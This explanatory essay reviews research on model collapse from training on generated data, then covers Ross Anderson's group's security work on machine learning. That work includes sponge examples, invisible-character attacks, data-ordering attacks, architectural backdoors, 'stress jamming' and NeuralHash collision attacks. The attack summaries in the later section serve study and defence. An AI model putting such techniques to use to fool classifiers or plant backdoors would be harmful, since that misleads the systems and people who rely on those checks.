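N(μₙ, Σₙ) is the curve in generation n, with mean μₙ and variance Σₙ. D₀ is the original distribution, and E is the average over many repetitions of the whole process. W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two one-dimensional bell curves with means μ and μ′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, its square is (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)².

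The variance shrinks to zero even though every estimate of it is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of a long series of such factors tends towards zero. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With 100 samples per generation, the typical loss is about 1% of the variance each time, and the variance has no tendency to return to its original value. O'Reilly's *Model Collapse*, which describes a home-made version of the experiment, explains the shrinkage by saying that once the standard deviation has dropped from 1 to 0.9, the next sample is more likely to give 0.8 than 1.1.

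Shumailov and colleagues took the proof of this part largely from earlier work by Alemohammad and colleagues. According to Suresh and colleagues, the spread gets close to zero after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. A model trained on a million samples per generation would take about a million generations to get there.

Meanwhile the mean drifts. With 100 samples, the first estimate of the average height is typically off by about 1 cm. Each later generation starts from the previous estimate and adds its own error. The mean therefore takes a random walk, and its average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of generations.

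The two results are consistent. In almost every run, the steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, and the mean comes to rest. The average distance is infinite only because of a few rare runs in which the spread first becomes enormous and the mean moves very far. A typical run ends with imaginary people who are all the same height, perhaps 10 cm from the true average. The article's statement that the approximation will "diverge arbitrarily far from the original" is therefore true of the average but not of a typical run.

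Using more samples in each generation than in the last would help. The supplement shows that the average distance then stays finite, though it doesn't fall to zero, if the number of samples grows fast enough, for example with the square of the generation number.

Shumailov and colleagues also simulated the process, with between 100 and ten million samples per generation. Over a thousand or more generations, the mean and standard deviation drifted considerably unless each generation had more than about 100,000 samples. They then pooled the data from all generations and fitted each new curve to the whole pool. This kept the error in the standard deviation below about 0.2, compared with nearly 1 without the pool. They describe the changes as "inevitable, although attenuated", but the improvement is large, and a pool of old and new data resembles the web more than a complete replacement does.

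### Experiments on simple generative models

The team then tested two kinds of model that need little enough computation to train from scratch many times. One was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as several overlapping bell curves. The original data formed two artificial clusters of points. In each generation the team drew a thousand points from the current model and fitted the next model to those points. By generation 50 the model no longer matched the shape of the clusters, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a single point.

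A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. Feeding random numbers into the decoder creates new pictures. The team trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then trained each new autoencoder on pictures from the previous one. By generation 20, the pictures looked like a blend of all the digits. This happened consistently in repeated runs.

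The team also measured the loss of variety by using the first encoder to compress pictures from nine later generations. The resulting numbers moved closer and closer to the average, so each generation contained fewer of the unusual digits that people had written.

In both experiments the models received no original data after the first generation. The results confirm that the mechanism works in real software, but provide little evidence about what happens when a developer mixes generated data with human data.

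### The language-model experiment

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on text of the kind they need. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small 125-million-parameter model that Meta had published, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

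perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 34 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. On the real test articles, OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards.

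The experiment continued as follows:

1. The team cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64.
2. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original.
3. The team fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, starting again from the published OPT-125m.
4. They repeated this for nine generations, and ran the whole experiment five times with different random numbers.

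In the first version, each model trained for five epochs on generated text alone. The article gives the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean an increase of 20 to 28 points, not a rise from 20 to 28, because the first model already scored 34 and the vertical axis of the graph runs from 35 to 60. The later models therefore scored somewhere between 54 and 62. That is much worse than 34 but much better than the 115 of a model that had seen no Wikipedia text in fine-tuning, so the models still learned part of the task, as the article acknowledges.

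In the second version, each model trained for ten epochs on data that included a random tenth of the original data. Perplexity remained between about 32 and 42, which the article calls "only minor degradation". A small share of real text apparently prevents most of the damage, although the longer training may also have helped. In VentureBeat's *The AI feedback loop*, Shumailov advised developers to keep their old data and include it whenever they retrain, even though this makes training more expensive.

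The team also used the first fine-tuned model to measure how probable the later models' text was. More of the text became highly predictable, which fits the loss of rare cases from the real data, while a small part became so improbable that the first model would never have produced it. The later models were therefore also adding errors of their own.

The generated datasets contained many repeated phrases, as language models' output often does. To check whether repetition alone caused the decline, the team penalised the models for repeating phrases. The models then used less suitable words to avoid repeats, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition is therefore not the whole explanation. However, a penalty that lowers the quality of the text will also harm any model trained on that text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples.

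The way the experiment generated text raises a similar doubt. The theory assumes that each generation draws random samples from the model, but the experiment used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and picks the best at the end. Beam search favours common phrases, so it removes some of the tails whatever the size of the dataset.

Other features of the experiment made it milder than the theory. Every generation started from a model that Meta had trained on human text, and the prompts were real Wikipedia passages. The team also used the best-performing model from each generation to produce the next dataset.

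### The jackrabbits

The most famous result is a single example, in which six generations of models continued a passage about who designed English church towers in the fourteenth century. The table describes their continuations.

| Generation | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Revival architecture, including an "18th-century" church that dates from the late 19th |
| 1 | St Peter's Basilica "in Rome" or "in Buenos Aires", and Pope Innocent III |
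| 3 | St Peter's Basilica, now supposedly part of the Mormon church, twice |
| 5 | A list of 24 languages |
| 7 | An invented interview with *The New York Times* |
| 9 | Jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails |

The example makes the idea easy to grasp, but it is poor evidence because it is only one prompt out of many, and the output of generation 0, which was trained only on human text, already contradicted itself. The perplexity scores are a better measure of the decline because they cover the whole test set.

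The jackrabbit example was popular with journalists, who didn't always describe it accurately. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reported that the last model continuously repeated one phrase about black-tailed jackrabbits, when in fact the colour changed each time. It also said that the researchers had made their own language model.

### What changed before publication

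The preprint attributed error to two sources, finite samples and the model. The *Nature* article split the second into limited expressiveness and imperfect training. The preprint proved that the average distance from the original grows without limit, but it did not prove that the variance shrinks to zero, which is half of the published theorem. The preprint also underestimated the average distance because it counted the drift in the curve's width only in the last generation. The article's supplement corrects this. The experiments on Gaussian mixtures and autoencoders moved from the main text to the supplement, leaving only the language model experiments in the article itself.

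In the 2023 abstract, the team warned that "use of model-generated content in training causes irreversible defects". In 2024 they changed "use" to "indiscriminate use". This was more accurate, because they had found in their own test that keeping a tenth of the real data could avoid most of the damage. They kept "irreversible", although the word applies only when no human data is added back in training.

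The article described the language-model results less carefully than the preprint had. The preprint's introduction reported "only early signs of model collapse" in fine-tuned models. The article dropped that phrase and stated that model collapse occurs, though it added that complete collapse "may or may not occur" after a small number of generations. The experiments were the same, and the preprint's description fits them better.

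Both versions describe the effect as universal among generative models. Shumailov went further in an interview with Scientific American, saying that it was "100 percent already happening as well" in more complicated models. According to the article, the team could easily have repeated the experiments with larger language models trained from scratch. They chose not to because training even one moderately large model would have emitted twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime.

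## Does model collapse threaten AI models in practice?

The main theory in the *Nature* article assumes that each model learns only from the output of the one before. On the real web, generated text joins the human writing already there, and developers don't discard all the human text they have collected each time they finish a model. Shumailov and colleagues' own tests suggested that this difference matters, since pooling old data or keeping a tenth of the original text removed most of the damage.

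### Keeping the old data

In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, centred their objection on this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared two ways of training a series of models. Under "replace", each model learns only from the latest generated data, while under "accumulate" it learns from the original data and everything generated since.

Their mathematical argument uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a weight and adding up the results. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then writes new labels for the same examples, with some random noise added, and the next model learns from those. Every fit picks up a little error from the noise. Under "replace", the average squared error after n generations is

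σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

and under "accumulate" it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. By generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its random error moves the estimate only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The series in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However many generations follow, the error stays within 64% of the first model's.

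The table shows this calculation for ten features, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, which give the first model an error of 0.1.

| What the models learn from | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| The latest generated data | 10 |
| The latest generated data, in steadily growing amounts | About 0.5 |
| All the data so far | 0.16 |
| The same total amount of real data | 0.0009 |

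Keeping the old data prevents the runaway error, while a larger supply of purely generated data only slows its growth. But the last two rows show that the model learned nothing from the generated data. With 11,100 examples in the pool, it does worse than the first model did with 111.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested neural networks, training language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation's model produced a new set of stories as large as the original, which they either added to the training data or used to replace it. The loss on test stories rose with every generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This held for every model size they tried and at two settings of the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely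 tokens.

The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules kept a roughly constant loss for eight generations when data accumulated. Autoencoders trained on 200,000 photographs of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. This looks like early model collapse, the loss of rare cases, although the experiment's main result is that accumulating data avoids collapse.

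### The case for concern

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the quality and variety of image generators' output fell when the models trained on their own pictures, according to *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024). Researchers call this "going mad", after mad cow disease. The team tested training on only generated pictures, on generated pictures plus a fixed set of real ones, and on generated pictures plus new real ones in every generation. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, almost all these experiments drew a fixed number of pictures from the newest model instead of letting generated pictures accumulate.

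In one test that let data accumulate, the measured difference between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team counted this as a failure, while Gerstgrasser's team took the same graph as evidence that accumulation works, because the error stopped growing.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper by Alemohammad and colleagues, distinguishes mitigating the problem, which means keeping the error below some limit, from preventing it, which requires later models to do at least as well as the first. The paper reports that nobody had yet fully prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside knowledge. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

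Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made the most pessimistic argument about mixed data. They asked what happens when a fixed share of a growing dataset is synthetic, meaning that models generated it. For linear regression with many more examples than features, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the average squared difference between the labels the real and synthetic rules would give. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't contain n, so beyond some point more data stop helping.

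They write in their abstract that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for this, which is true, but the damage at that share is small. If c² is 1, the lasting error is 0.0001. With 100 features and a noise variance of 1, the ordinary error stays above that until the dataset reaches a million examples. At a synthetic share of 50%, the lasting error is 0.25, and the ordinary error falls to that level at only 400 examples. Developers of large language models use trillions of tokens, so a small lasting error could eventually matter to them, but the formula describes regression and can't be used to predict when.

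The experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* partly support the theory. On handwritten digits, more data helped less and then stopped helping as the synthetic share grew. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter language model on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the model's improvement. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowdown.

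The language experiments on both sides used stories written by language models as their "real" data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral, an open model, wrote the stories that Dohmatob's team used. These stories had probably already lost much of the variety of human prose, so the experiments are a weak test of whether that variety survives.

### Which errors last?

The two theorems don't contradict each other. Gerstgrasser's team proved that the error stays bounded when data accumulate, while Dohmatob's team asked whether more data still reduce it. They didn't in the table above, where a hundred times as much data left the model slightly worse.

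They also assume different kinds of error. In Gerstgrasser's regression, the noise is random and differs in each generation, so part of it cancels out in a large pool. The proof also requires that the original data stay in the pool, that each generation adds a batch of equal size, and that a linear model suits the data. Dohmatob's theorem assumes that the synthetic data are consistently wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink, so averaging can't remove the error. The theorem covers any data with this fault, so a large set of biased human labels would do the same harm.

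Generated text contains both random and systematic errors. A rare word missing from a sample by chance is a random error. A model makes a systematic error when it always favours common phrases or repeats the same false fact. Systematic errors are probably the greater danger for large developers, because they use enormous samples. If newer models write more accurate text, though, c² falls, and so does the lasting error.

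Newer mathematical results also depend on the kind of error. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) covers repeated estimates of a bell curve's mean and spread, the setting of the *Nature* theorem. It proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, as does a share that shrinks to zero slowly enough. However, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly as the share of real data shrinks, so real data still matter over any practical number of generations.

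*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) considers image generators that work by removing noise step by step. Even when a fixed share of each generation's training pictures is fresh and real, one systematic error, caused by cutting the diffusion process short, is enough to make the models drift away from the real pictures. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse and that earlier work had underestimated how much human data developers need. The three papers give different impressions of how serious the threat is.

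The source of generated data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. Under its theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the source of that data doesn't itself depend on a model that keeps drifting. A company that trains a small model on the output of one fixed larger model is in roughly this position. The small model will inherit the larger one's faults, but those faults don't grow with each generation unless the small model's output is fed back into the training data.

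### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "model collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of them incompatible. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they had a side in the dispute, but readers can check the list of definitions without sharing their opinion. The table sorts the main results by those definitions.

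| What "collapse" means | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Yes, in regression | No, in regression |
| Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes in regression and for faces, no in the TinyStories test |
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in regression and for bell curves | No, in regression |
| More data help less than they should | Yes | Yes, in regression |
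| Variety shrinks towards zero | Yes, for bell curves | No, for faces, though some variety went |
| Separate kinds of data vanish or blend | Yes, for handwritten digits | Unclear |
| Rare cases disappear | Yes, when a model simply counts items | Some did, for faces |
| Models produce things unlike any real data | Yes, in the Wikipedia test | Unclear |

The regression results don't apply to the last four rows. In the regression setting, the examples' features and the amount of noise stay the same in every generation, so rare cases can't be lost even when each generation replaces the data. The best-known proof that accumulation is safe therefore doesn't cover early model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had worked out how keeping old data affects the definitions that don't depend on average error.

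Schaeffer and colleagues use the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues to show how easily a paper can switch between meanings of "model collapse". The preprint defined collapse by lost tails and blended data, but its theorem on bell curves proved that the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts away, and it would grow even if the tails survived. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the part of the distance due to the spread goes to zero. That part actually approaches a positive constant, but it remains bounded, so their point stands.

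They make a similar complaint about the language-model experiment. As they read the preprint, the models' error rose at first and then settled, and most of the generated text became more typical. The preprint called this collapse mainly because later models also produced some text that the first model never would have. By several of the other definitions, the models had not collapsed.

Few papers on collapse state how long it takes. For the model that counts items and reproduces their frequencies, the average time until only one item is left is proportional to

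number of samples × entropy of the original data

where entropy measures variety. Public text runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that people could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse beginning.

The reassuring figure applies only to the most extreme outcome, and rare items disappear far sooner. In the same model, an item that appears ten times in the original data has about an even chance of disappearing within thirty generations, no matter how large the dataset is.

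Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not rise catastrophically but that models will lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how fast. They base this on their description of how leading companies train models, with more computing power, more and better data, and generated text accumulating alongside human text. They can document some of this, such as Meta's increase from 1.4 trillion training tokens for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third. They support the claim that data quality keeps rising more with argument than with measurement. Even so, their forecast is more plausible than the prediction that generated text on the web will make future models useless, because it doesn't assume that developers will discard data they already have.

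### Filtering and verification

Developers can check generated data before they train on it, for example by automatically running generated code against tests or comparing answers to mathematics problems with known answers. These checks add outside information, which *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* found was missing from closed loops.

Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are right. This filtering corresponds to a lower c² in Dohmatob's formula, and the next model is trained on better answers than the first model gave.

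A filter can only reject what a model has produced, so it can't restore a topic the model never writes about, such as an uncommon disease. A filter can also make the loss worse. If 1% of the generated texts are in an unusual style and the filter accepts them half as often as the others, the style's share drops to about 0.5% after one round, and to about 0.03% after five if each new model learns only from what the filter accepted. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse in this way.

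Verification therefore works best where correctness has a clear test and variety matters less, as in arithmetic. For essays or conversation, a filter usually has to rely on some measure of good writing, which may favour typical writing. Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that rigorous studies of filtering were lacking. Several have appeared since, but *Preventing Model Collapse* still describes filtering as a strategy under active investigation.

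### Synthetic data in current training

Nobody can directly measure the share of AI text in a collection of web pages, because most AI text isn't labelled. Schaeffer and colleagues cite figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that give a rough indication of scale. In February 2024 he estimated that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth as many as people produced. That estimate is old and includes private conversations that never reach the web, so it doesn't show the share of web text that is AI-generated.

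*SynthSentry* (2026) addresses the measurement problem with a tool that looks for synthetic text in training data. It notes that earlier studies showed how collapse happens but gave developers no procedure for judging an unlabelled dataset. It also cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution, where the rare cases are, instead of weakening the whole distribution evenly. A detector that relies on averages could therefore miss the damage, so *SynthSentry* checks for changes in the tail.

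Generated text enters training data through contamination of the web, but developers also produce it on purpose. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), they do so because demand for training data is outrunning supply. In an early example, TinyStories, developers aimed for a narrow range of text and had language models write stories in the vocabulary of a small child. Very small models trained on these stories could write coherent sentences.

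The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as the defining risk of training agents in a loop on synthetic data from their own output. It reports experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing gains and eventually made models worse. It also warns that small models trained on a larger model's output often fail on rare knowledge, and that drawing synthetic data from only a few sources makes a model more fragile than drawing it from many. The standard remedy it gives is to keep real human data in the training data.

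*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also argues for variety among models. It describes a worry that people who rely on these models will draw on a steadily narrower range of ideas. No experiment with a series of small models can settle whether this will happen, because it depends on what people read and write.

Some evidence suggests that careful data collection has so far outweighed any pollution from AI text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Datasets assembled from the web became more useful even though the amount of AI text on it presumably grew in the later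 years.

Patel and Han didn't separate human-written from generated text, and some of the improvement came from better filtering. They measured the improvement on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. A text collection could improve on all ten while losing dialects, minority opinions or obscure facts that no question covers.

### What falling loss can show

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of how well its models do this, and is the best public evidence about the largest models. It also proposes perplexity as a measure that companies could share when setting safety standards.

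METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper describes results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Their log-perplexity, for which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means that perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year in the second. Kaplan (2026) then published a similar record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

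These figures are hard to reconcile with the more dramatic predictions. If generated text on the web were already ruining new models, their loss should have risen, or at least stopped falling, as the text spread, but the fastest improvement came last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, which could be read as an early sign of collapse. The blog instead attributes theTINY gain to OpenAI making most of its progress in those years in later stages of training. Whatever the cause, the slow period ended without anyone removing AI text from the web.

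But the record doesn't rule out harm from generated text. Better methods, more computing power and better data may have outweighed some damage, and the loss might have fallen further without the generated text. Measuring any damage would require comparing models trained with and without that text.

A model can also lose rare cases while its average improves. Log-perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose that rare words make up one token in a thousand of the test text, and that a new model gives them a hundredth of the probability the old one did. The loss on each rare word rises by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, but the average rises by only 0.0046. Eleven days of progress at the 2026 rate of improvement would offset that rise.

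The logarithm gives some protection, because a model that gave a near-zero probability to a word in the test would incur a very large penalty, which might show up even in the average. But the test can't penalise a model for forgetting something that isn't in the test. OpenAI's test consists of one company's code, so it contains little about minority languages or uncommon diseases.

The blog Don't Worry About the Vase gives further reasons for caution. OpenAI says the test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts this.

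The curve also leaves out everything after pretraining. As Kaplan points out, loss describes the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. This later training can itself reduce variety. Schaeffer and colleagues consider lost diversity a problem already, and cite a 2024 paper by Murthy and colleagues, which found that training models to behave as people want narrows the range of concepts they express. This narrowing differs from model collapse because it doesn't require a chain of models that learn from one another, but it could contribute to collapse, since model-written text on the web comes mostly from finished assistants rather than raw models.

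A more direct test would measure the average loss on rare data only, which Schaeffer and colleagues call tail risk. A developer could collect human-written texts from before 2022 on uncommon subjects, keep them out of training, and score every new model on them separately. If loss on those texts stopped falling or rose while the overall average loss fell, that would be evidence of early collapse, though the developer would still have to check that generated training data caused the change.

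## How did security engineering shape the group's work on AI?

Anderson wrote about the security of machine learning ten years before the group published its first attack on a neural network. In the 2008 edition of *Security Engineering* he warned that anyone who built an intrusion detector by data mining ran a serious risk of discriminating against people. He added that a builder who used a neural network would have no way to explain the system's rules to a court. He quoted the warning in *New Directions?*, a chapter of the 2020 edition.

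By then banks and email companies had used machine learning against fraud and spam for about twenty years, and criminals had learned to fool it. Spammers sent spam to accounts they controlled and marked it "not spam". Ticket fraudsters bought an ordinary ticket from London to New York, passed the checks, then switched to a riskier destination such as Lagos just before departure. Anderson complained in his 2021 slides that the many engineers who had taken up neural networks since 2012 didn't know this history. He wrote that system engineers had known for decades to plan for the worst case, but "today's ML enthusiasts ignore it".

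### Anderson's advice to engineers

Five ideas recur in Anderson's lectures, blog posts and textbook. Each has a counterpart among the group's papers:

- Design for the worst case, since an attacker will look for the inputs that cost the most. This is the argument of *Sponge Examples*.
- Sanitise inputs, as programmers do for websites. *Bad Characters* applies this to text.
- Defend the whole system, including the parts that nobody thinks of as machine learning. In *ImpNet* the weak part is the compiler.
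- Where robustness costs too much, settle for an alarm. The Taboo Trap is an alarm of this kind.
- Ask who pays for failure. In his CV, Anderson wrote that trouble follows when Alice guards a system but Bob pays if it fails. *Talking Trojan* looks at the incentives of firms that receive reports of flaws.

The third idea includes most of the others. Anderson told an audience in June 2021 that engineers should design secure systems that have classifiers as components, and stop concentrating on "secure" classifiers, according to an abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *ICSA Colloquium/SPT Seminar* (2024).

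A carmaker, for example, can make its vision software less sensitive, so that it is harder to fool, and add radar and ultrasonic sensors so that the car depends less on its cameras. Alternatively, it can leave one component so fragile that an attack sets off an alarm, and have the car switch to a cautious mode. This fragility can be useful in the complete car, even though a designer who looked only at the classifier would see it as a fault.

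Anderson's textbook also gives evidence against relying on alarms. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Automatic emergency braking might have stopped the car, but Uber had turned it off because of its false alarms. The company relied instead on a safety driver, who was watching television. Even a trained airline crew needs about eight seconds to regain proper control after an autopilot fails. An alarm in a car is therefore useful only if it rarely goes off by mistake and the car can respond without waiting for a person.

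Anderson also cites Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who explained why machine learning had largely failed to detect intruders in real networks. Developers lacked training data, mistakes had serious consequences, and the software could not cope with new kinds of attack. An alarm for adversarial examples has the same difficulty, because its designer must define what normal inputs look like.

### Robots and manners

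Anderson and Shumailov gave the most unusual statement of the outlook in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*. They wrote it as a keynote for an IEEE conference and a NATO symposium in 2021, but the IEEE dropped it from the proceedings after a disagreement that involved a video of the talk. The paper contains no experiments and starts with an incident in Berkeley, where Shumailov tried to walk past a food-delivery robot on the pavement. The robot, which had a smiling face on its screen, accelerated and kept bumping into him until he stepped into the road.

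Security engineers usually begin by working out who somebody is, as when a bank's computer checks a password or a cash machine checks a card and PIN. A robot taxi in Naples or Delhi can't identify every pedestrian who steps out and raises a hand, or every cow. It has to judge what others intend and signal what it is about to do. People do this with manners, such as a nod to an oncoming driver on a narrow street. Anderson and Shumailov regard manners as a kind of security protocol in which intent matters more than identity.

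They suggest that people could use a hand sign to send a drone away, much as software already keeps drones out of restricted airspace. Delivery robots could carry number plates so that people can report them. Firms have a reason to cooperate, because annoyed pedestrians have already started tipping robots over.

The paper's most useful idea for security is "stress jamming", an attack on the alarms in which someone floods an area with adversarial examples to force every machine there into its cautious mode. A machine that keeps falling back to this mode can't do its job, just as people can't stay alert all the time without harming their health. Since adversarial examples often work on more than one model, a single design could affect many cars. Anderson and Shumailov left stress jamming for others to investigate, but it is a serious objection to their own preferred defence, since stopping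 the cars may be the attacker's aim.

### Did the outlook produce the papers?

Anderson gave most of these explanations after the main attacks had appeared, so they may make the research look more planned than it was. *Bad Characters*, for instance, grew out of an accidental discovery. But the 2020 textbook, published a year before *Bad Characters*, already recommended that developers sanitise the inputs to machine learning systems, hire people to try to break in, and arrange for flaws to be disclosed and repaired.

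The data-ordering attack has the clearest link to older security work. Anderson begins his slides by noting that many systems break when an attacker can get at the random number generator, then asks whether SGD does too. On Light Blue Touchpaper he compared the attack to "preplay" fraud, in which a criminal who can predict a payment terminal's supposedly random number obtains the card's response in advance. A researcher who had never studied such frauds might still have tried changing the order of the data, but with less reason to expect harm.

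Hardware expertise also shaped much of the group's work on AI. Mullins and Zhao knew how chips run neural networks, and the central question of the early study of compressed networks came from their field. *Sponge Examples* also depended on hardware knowledge, such as how much energy a memory access takes and why some chips skip zeros. Without it, the group might have found slow translations but would have struggled to explain the energy used to process a picture.

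Papernot brought experience of attacks on machine learning, including attacks that transfer between models. He co-authored the papers on sponge examples, data ordering and hidden characters. His experience can't explain the Taboo Trap, which the group developed before he joined the collaboration.

The early work dealt with cameras because Bosch was interested in machine vision, but that interest explains much less about the later work on translation, search engines and compilers for ordinary programs.

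Some of the results would probably have appeared anyway. Pajola and Conti published their attack with invisible characters two months before *Bad Characters*. Alemohammad's team studied image generators trained on their own output the same year *The Curse of Recursion* appeared. Anderson's collaborators also pursued this kind of research without him in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, although Shumailov had by then spent years as his student.

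*Trojan Source*, *Talking Trojan* and the study of random number generators are the papers least likely to have been written without a background in security engineering. *Trojan Source* and the randomness study draw on old concerns of the field, such as malicious contributors to software and weakened cryptographic standards, and neither Mullins nor Papernot worked on either paper. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* probably belongs in the same group. The work on compression and model collapse could more easily have come from a machine learning department.

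### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Anderson turned to machine learning as a security control. Apple had announced that its devices would check users' photographs for child sexual abuse as they were backed up to iCloud, its online storage service. The proposed system worked roughly as follows:

1. A neural network on the phone turns each photograph into a short fingerprint, the NeuralHash.
2. The phone checks it against the fingerprints of known abuse images and attaches an encrypted voucher to the photograph.
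3. If enough photographs match, a cryptographic scheme lets Apple open the vouchers. Anderson first put the threshold at about ten and later at thirty.
4. Apple's staff or contractors look at the suspect pictures and report them.

In his first reaction, Anderson guessed that the network might recognise people whose faces appeared in the abuse images, or even a sofa, and so report victims years later. By October he was describing Apple's technology as perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash should give slightly altered copies of a picture the same fingerprint. This is a narrower task than recognising a face, so his worry about reporting victims was weaker than his others.

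Anderson's argument about adversarial examples was stronger. An abuser could edit an illegal picture until its fingerprint no longer matched, and a prankster could make a picture of a cat that did match. The network was on the phone, so an attacker could extract it and attack it with white-box access. People did so within weeks, and Anderson noted in his slides that it was easy to find different pictures with the same fingerprint and to construct a picture for a chosen fingerprint.

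Apple's threshold of thirty matches protects people much better from accidental matches than from deliberate attacks. If someone has 10,000 photographs and each has a one in 100,000 chance of matching by mistake, the expected number of false matches is 0.1, so thirty independent ones are practically impossible. But an attacker who can make matching pictures only has to get thirty of them into the victim's library. Apple's human reviewers should then clear the victim, but strangers will have looked at private photographs, and many such cases could keep the reviewers from real ones.

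Outside researchers had trouble testing Apple's system. Possessing abuse images is a crime whatever the reason, so academics couldn't use them in experiments, while criminals could test the system freely. Anderson wanted Apple to publish the full design, give researchers a set of fingerprints from legal pictures to work on, and limit searches to those a court had ordered. Otherwise, he wrote, Apple must abandon the technology.

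### Scanning on people's phones

Better software could reduce the errors, but it would not address Anderson's main objection, that somebody else could change the list of forbidden pictures. Apple said it would refuse to search for anything else. Anderson asked what it would do if an Australian court ordered it to look for missing children or evidence of war crimes. In other countries the list might include dissidents. He saw a change from occasional wiretaps under a warrant to permanent surveillance on everybody's phone.

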